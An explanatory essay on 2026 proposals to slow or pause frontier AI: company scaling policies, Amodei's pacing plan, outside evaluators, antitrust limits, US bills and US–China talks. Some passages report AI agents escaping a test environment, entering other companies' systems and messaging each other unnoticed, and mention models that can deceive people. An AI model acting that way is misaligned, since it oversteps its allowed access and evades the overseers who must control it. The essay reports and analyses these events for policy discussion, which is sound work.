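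Waiting would make the agreement harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues designed it for the AI of August 2025, when it was not obvious that existing models could do much to help create superintelligence. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so an agreement signed now would probably have to monitor how people use existing AI from the start, which the researchers warn might be impossible.

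## AI companies' own calls for a slowdown, 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI, publicly agreed that AI development should slow down, though none of them proposed stopping it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who published the most detailed plan, had written in January that even a substantial slowdown was out of the question.

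### Promises to pause under certain conditions

The companies had been making more limited promises since 2023. That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels loosely based on the biosafety levels of labs that handle dangerous germs. A model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, for example, would need much tighter security than earlier models. Anthropic promised that if its models became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready, it would stop training stronger ones until it had caught up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks over the next eight months.

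Unlike the open letter's six-month pause, this policy specified the conditions for starting and ending a pause. But Anthropic wrote the tests, ran them, judged the results and could change the policy at any time. Under the policy, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if its rivals continued. Under the third version of the policy, it would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both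 companies' promises were therefore weakest in a close race, when the temptation to neglect safety is greatest.

### From "untenable" to a request for brakes

On 26 January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings, but a slowdown was not among the main remedies. Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI, the right data and enough computation, was so simple that somebody would follow it. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade or force them to stop. He did think democracies could gain some time by denying China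 advanced chips, and could use that time to build AI more carefully.

The week before, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that they would prefer slower progress. Hassabis thought it would take international coordination, and Amodei pointed to rival countries building the same technology. Answering a question in a separate interview, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, but he did not commit his company to anything. Hunger strikers outside his London office had asked for roughly this four months earlier.

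In June Anthropic published an article on recursive self-improvement, which said the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Reece (2026), a software developer, found this hard to take seriously in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*. Reece thought a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, because it would keep that income while its competitors stopped advancing. According to Scientific American, Anthropic planned to spend the following months discussing with governments, researchers and rival companies whether a coordinated slowdown could work. The company saw little point in pausing alone, which it said would "change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion it wanted (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

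In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and entered other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face.

### The employees' statement

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement asking the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The employees argued that society might need more time, that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow everyone at once.

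Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement's signatories wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary. Their position is close to Carlsmith's suggestion of "building the brakes" first. Because the statement does not ask anyone to slow down now, people who disagreed with one another about whether the time had come could all readily sign it.

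On the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a saved copy of the list, counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gave 1,273 on 30 July, and the software developer Simon Willison gave 1,324 on 2 August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a comparison of the first day's signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

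| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These are small minorities, although many employees may not have seen the statement by then. Several signatories were very senior, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a comment that labs should start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. The day after the statement appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

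Pachocki went further in early September, writing in his essay *An Alien Mind* that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). Around the same time, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a "generational leap".

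Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about the threat AI posed to humanity. Amodei called for a slowdown within days, though Berkowitz (2026) cautioned in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that this was not necessarily a response to Coxon.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the start of the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the OpenAI incident, which had done little damage but alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

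Amodei still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. In his view, studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Nora Belrose had made a similar objection during the 2023 debate. Amodei considered the models of 2026 a "gold mine" for safety research, and thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

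He used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and secure each model, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so. He did not mean halting training. His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order.

First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would inspect the company's training methods and finished products, check that it kept its promises, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. The access matters for every later step because rivals are more likely to believe that a company has slowed down if someone independent can see its training runs.

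In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could advance without checks. Amodei expected this to need government help, partly for legal reasons.

The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. He thought the most feasible agreement was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and agreeing to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast," and he compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

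The comparison is imperfect because inspectors could count missiles, whereas a speed limit on AI research would require them to know how much of a company's progress came from its own models. That is much harder to measure than the size of a training run. A few hidden missiles also hardly changed the balance, but a country that cheated on a speed limit could use each gain to produce the next one faster.

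### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei wanted to slow down without giving up America's lead, which limits how long a slowdown under his plan could last. In November he estimated that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

If American companies have a nine-month lead and work at half speed while Chinese companies continue as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 18 months. By then the Americans are nine months behind where they would have been. If they slow by only a quarter, the lead lasts three years, but the total delay is still nine months. Slowing down instead of pausing therefore spreads the delay over a longer period but doesn't increase it. The "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for is more than a nine-month lead allows, unless China also slows down or tighter chip controls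 hold it back.

This calculation treats the two countries' progress as independent. But Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, so an American slowdown would probably slow them too. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is optimistic for a different reason, arguing that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, research labour depends increasingly on computing power, so the United States could slow down and still overtake a rival that had drawn level. That would protect the country's position, but only by speeding up AI research when AI was most capable and probably most dangerous. It also depends on export controls continuing to work, a problem Parrack discusses.

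### How the other companies replied

Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and called the embedded evaluators a great idea (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He said OpenAI would admit them too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis and Microsoft head Satya Nadella also agreed, according to Parekh, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. The White House dismissed the alarm.

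Musk's company rents data centre capacity to Anthropic, as Berkowitz pointed out, so Musk was endorsing a large customer. The only specific commitment in Altman's reply concerned evaluators. Neither man offered in those messages to delay a particular training run. Still, heads of rival labs were now publicly agreeing on the need to slow down. In 2023, such agreement had covered only the danger, in the one-sentence statement on extinction.

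### What the companies did

Before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident, and in August it had said it would slow work on Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. It released Astra on 3 September, so the delay was probably a matter of weeks. OpenAI also said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about the same time as Astra and went ahead with its public share sale on 19 November.

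Anthropic acted fairly quickly on evaluators. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio as an evaluator and mentioned early talks with Hugging Face.

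METR's team had six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A team that small can ask for records and talk to staff, but it cannot watch everything in a company with thousands of employees. METR will publish its findings, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive material. Accenture is less obviously independent. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate, and Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

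*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, lists what Anthropic had already done and proposes a law based on five principles. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table compares the principles with Anthropic's own conduct, mostly as Parekh describes it.

| What the law would require | What Anthropic did voluntarily |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | Published risk reports, several of which METR reviewed |
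| Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block training or release | Admitted outside evaluators, but kept the final decision |
| Embedded evaluators | Brought in METR, Accenture and SecureBio |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve the next one | Adopted a 14-day wait |
| Capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety has kept up | Delayed its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models |

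Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more, to improve alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei wrote that no particular incident had caused the delay. The company would not make new frontier models generally available until it had better software for detecting misuse, though it had released Claude Fable 5.2 that same month. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following. Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the 14-day wait could grow. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reported that OpenAI repeated its own calls for guardrails when the sequel appeared.

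The training delay is the clearest case of a leading company slowing down after its chief executive called for it. Six weeks is a lot to give up if American labs are only a few months apart, but it is short compared with the year or two that Amodei thought safety research could use.

The 14-day wait would delay development less than the proposed law. During the wait, Anthropic may use a new model for safety and security but not to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and the critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while those under the proposed law would total 360 to 540 days, close to the lower end of Amodei's target. Even these totals overstate the delay, because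 researchers could keep using the previous model to improve the next one while they waited. The 14-day wait does give safety researchers a short head start with each new model, which is probably its main benefit.

### Self-interest and the option of simply stopping

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or part of it, bends regulation to its own advantage. Strict rules may protect a rich company from competition because it can afford evaluators and lawyers that a start-up cannot. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya made a similar charge in September 2026, writing that Amodei was arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating power in Anthropic.

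Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer who signed the July statement, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that critics preferred to look for hidden motives because the alternative was frightening. Amodei's proposals also don't fit the charge of regulatory capture very well. They exempt companies far from the frontier, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the proposals would let states pass stricter laws and leave companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for a weak national law that replaced everything else.

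A speed limit would still help whichever company was ahead when it took effect, because rivals would find it harder to catch up. Amodei recommended coordinated pacing as a way for developers to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". So Sacks could be partly right about the effect even if he is wrong about Anthropic's motives. But a rule that reduced a serious risk of catastrophe could be worth having even if it made Anthropic richer, and the government could limit that advantage with ordinary competition policy.

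In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, accepted that competition was driving a race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry police itself. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can punish banks, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. The objection about bank supervisors is the better one, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot fine it or stop a training run. Amodei's November proposals would partly fix this by giving the government or licensed testers the power to block models.

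Some critics ask why the companies don't stop. Häggström compared them to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In September he understood Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50, but he thought the only safe course was to stop the car. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised his estimate of the proposed speed to 85.

Anthropic answers that somebody else would take the lead. Amodei adds that a responsible company at the front can start a "race to the top", in which its rivals copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is some evidence for this. Mowshowitz replies that a company trying to win the race to superintelligence also speeds up its rivals, and that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate".

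Fear of losing the lead is a reasonable argument against one company stopping for years, but not against a delay of a few months. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced a six-week delay. One day's price is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that investors will always punish a company for being cautious.

Amodei's case against a pause rests partly on competition, but in his November essay he also argued that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This promise is also conditional, but it is vaguer than the 2023 policy because Amodei gives no test for what would change the company's mind.

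### Whether a joint slowdown would be legal

The second step of Amodei's plan, common limits among competing companies, could break American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products could easily count as one. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled by promising not to make such agreements.

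Citing safety does not automatically protect an agreement between competitors from US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem, and said the engineers should take it to Congress. AI companies that agreed privately to limit training because racing is dangerous would be relying on much the same argument.

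On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Public statements alone seem like weak evidence of such an agreement. Competitors may reach the same opinion and say so, and the law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even regulation that would reduce competition. The subscribers would have a stronger case if they found that the companies had privately agreed to delay particular models.

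Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said publicly that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws, ABC News reported. Both are right, but about different measures. A company needs no one's permission to admit evaluators, publish its safety research or delay its own model, but it takes a real legal risk if it agrees with a competitor on how fast both may advance.

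In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). An exemption could protect agreements that have little to do with safety, such as those to keep prices high or shut out smaller rivals. With guidance, the Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but customers can still sue, as the September suit shows, and those who win can collect three times their losses.

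A law that itself limited the pace of AI development would avoid most of this difficulty, because each company would be obeying a public rule instead of making a deal with its competitors. It would also bind companies that did not want to slow down.

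## How governments and voters have responded

By early December 2026, no national government had ordered AI companies to stop training frontier models. The most direct attempt was an American bill, introduced on 23 September by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

### The American bill to ban superintelligence

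Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, justified the bill by citing recent escapes of AI agents, including more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

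The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

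The definition of superintelligence matters most because the ban on it has no end date. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's leading models arguably meet that description already, so they could be among the systems whose destruction the new department would supervise. The text of the bill, as Stan reports it, is stricter and requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, though a court could spend years deciding what counts as a domain. A system would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its other abilities.

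Casar told reporters that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Existing models can deceive people, so the ban, taken literally, would outlaw them. Under the sponsors' milder summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

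An individual who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. A company could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action that forces it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

The length of the pause would depend a lot on the president. A president who disliked the pause could fill the department quickly and have it issue weak rules, while one who wanted it to last could leave posts empty. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and it was running within months, mostly because it absorbed existing agencies. A department of AI would have to hire scarce specialists whom AI companies pay very well.

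The bill would require the government to pursue international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but American companies would have to pause in the meantime, even if China did not. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory pause without a treaty. If Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's, they could lose that lead before the department finished its rules.

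Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself. But in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants a verifiable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Unless both houses pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

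### Other bills in Congress

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, however, lifting the moratorium would also require laws on job losses and on union labour in data centre construction, so safety laws alone would not end it.

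Most other proposals would regulate AI without stopping it.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, create a department | Stops runs of 10²⁵ operations or more until rules exist |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Stop construction of new AI data centres | Limits future growth; existing sites keep working |
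| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Require developers to take part in a federal testing programme | None directly, though officials would draw up options for preventing superintelligence |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft | Representative Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Set rules for frontier developers, with independent verifiers | No general pause |
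| Stop Rogue AI Act, September 2026 | Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) | Publish voluntary standards for using AI agents safely | None |

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill is probably the most serious rival to Sanders's, because it has a sponsor from each party. Its threshold, according to Congress Docket, is 10²⁶ operations, ten times Sanders's, and it would fine violators at least $1 million a day. It asks officials to study options that include nationalising AI development. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office describes a bill that relies instead on private verification bodies, which resemble the outside evaluators that Anthropic has voluntarily let in. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, contrasted the voluntary guidelines of the Stop Rogue AI Act with the check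 on corporate power that Sanders and Casar wanted.

In Congress, "AI moratorium" can also mean a ban on regulating AI. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) describes a House bill for a temporary moratorium on certain state laws that restrict AI. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year version from a budget bill. Senators were unwilling to stop states from regulating AI, but this does not mean they wanted to halt AI development.

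### Britain and the European Union

The nearest British equivalent is Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligence, which has no government backing.

The European Union's AI Act, which is already in force, uses the same threshold as Sanders, 10²⁵ FLOP, but for a much milder purpose. A company whose model passes it must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. No American regulator has as much power over a frontier model. But the Act mainly governs what companies put on the market and exempts much of the research and testing that comes before, so a company could keep training a model that it never sold in Europe. The Commission can deter developers somewhat by making a dangerous model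 unprofitable in Europe, but a developer that mostly wanted the model for its own research would lose little.

### How the Trump administration's position moved

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the administration's main argument against a pause, that America cannot stop developing AI because China will continue. In June he said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September he went further and said that if China pulled away "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

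Two days after Amodei published his plan for a slowdown, President Donald Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026)). He also claimed that he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The next day the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves, although the heads of those companies had said over the weekend that they needed help.

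Bessent had already softened his position on talks. By 16 September he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*, and on 20 September he proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. Trump nevertheless told the United Nations two days later that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

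On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House saw AI mostly as a national security issue. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

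This is a real change from September, because by accepting guardrails the president has conceded that AI poses some risk. His position leaves room for testing, incident reports and perhaps some security rules, but not for a compulsory pause, which is among the strictest forms of regulation.

Bessent's argument hardly applies to a joint pause with inspections. The United States has not offered one, so nobody knows how China would respond. Trump's statement to the United Nations that America was ahead of China "by a lot" also weakens the administration's case, because a bigger lead would let the country stop for longer without falling behind.

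### What China has said, and the talks

China officially supports human control of AI but opposes limits that would hold China back. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, says developers should ensure AI always remains under human control. It also says all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and condemns exclusive groups that hinder others from developing it, an obvious reference to American controls on chip exports. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee added preventing loss of control to the principles of its AI safety framework. Neither document proposes a halt or a cap on training.

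Some Chinese scientists have gone further. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, researchers including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Such a rule would restrict recursive self-improvement, though how much would depend on how readily humans gave their approval. The Chinese scientists were not speaking for their government.

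The Chinese press reacted with suspicion to Amodei's call for a slowdown. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. A state newspaper chooses its experts, so the article is better evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear than of what Chinese researchers think. But the suspicion has some basis. Amodei wanted to slow down without losing the American lead and favoured chip controls to protect it, which a Chinese official could reasonably read as a request for China to stay behind.

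The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is similarly cautious. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent had kept chip export controls out of the proposal. The agreement may have been only in principle, since *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), published on 3 October, still described an emergency notification system as something the United States would propose.

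On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He was about to leave for Shenzhen, where a meeting between Trump and Xi was to take the dialogue further, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that neither country had committed to slowing development.

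An alert channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate cyberattack, which would be useful with or without a pause. But it wouldn't let either side check what the other is doing. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be a much bigger step. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow took nine years to get from their hotline, set up in 1963, to their first treaty limiting strategic weapons, signed in 1972.

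### What the polls measure

American voters are more worried than their government. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast", according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October 2026. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each.

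These are large majorities, but neither question was about a ban. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want a treaty, stricter liability, or just fewer chatbots in schools. Respondents can also answer "too fast" without considering lost medicines, slower growth or China, which aren't in the question. The Quinnipiac figure combines people who are very concerned with those who are somewhat concerned, and a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sensibly be somewhat concerned and still want development to continue.

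In its 2025 poll, the Future of Life Institute came closer to asking about a ban, and also got a figure of 64%. But its question included the reassuring possibility that scientists might one day agree superintelligence was safe, and many people will agree that something dangerous should wait until then. A question about stopping for twenty years, or permanently, would probably get less support.

Small changes in a question also affect the results. In spring 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults supported a pause on AI research, while the polling company YouGov, using several wordings, got between 58% and 61%. Rethink Priorities let people say they were neutral, and about a fifth did, so some of the people who support a pause in polls evidently don't have a firm opinion.

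A better poll would have people choose among an American pause while China continues, a joint pause with inspectors, rules without a pause, and no change. I expect the joint pause would get much more support than the American one, but the polls above aren't enough to tell.

Politicians seem to think the public wants regulation. The week Sanders introduced his bill, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California had just signed an order to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Both governors are possible presidential candidates in 2028.

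### Votes against data centres

The clearest votes on AI-related issues were local. On 3 November 2026, midterm election day, people in 10 states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

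Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Few of these voters were trying to prevent superintelligence. Cappelletti cites a poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. These grievances have brought together people who agree on little else, including Sanders and Steve Bannon.

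A company can address most objections to its data centres without training a smaller model. It can pay for its own power supply, recycle its cooling water or build in a less populated area. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro's order requires developers who want state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment, and to get local approval first. The order does not restrict what models can be trained in data centres that meet those terms.

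Suppose local opposition did delay every new site for frontier training by six months. Training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so at any given date the largest run would be smaller by a factor of:

5^(6 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.2

Algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. Counting gains in both computing power and algorithms, effective computation has been growing about 14-fold a year, and at that rate a factor of 2.2 equals about three and a half months of progress. That is more than twice the roughly six weeks by which Anthropic postponed its next training run, but it assumes that every site is delayed. About forty towns can't delay every site in a country with more than 19,000 municipalities, although each refusal would have more effect if sites with enough electricity were scarce.

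A national moratorium like the one in Sanders's March 2026 bill, *S. 4214*, would have a much larger effect than a local one, because companies could not move to the next county. They could still put newer chips in existing buildings, shift computing power from customers to training, or build abroad. The bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since the day he introduced it.
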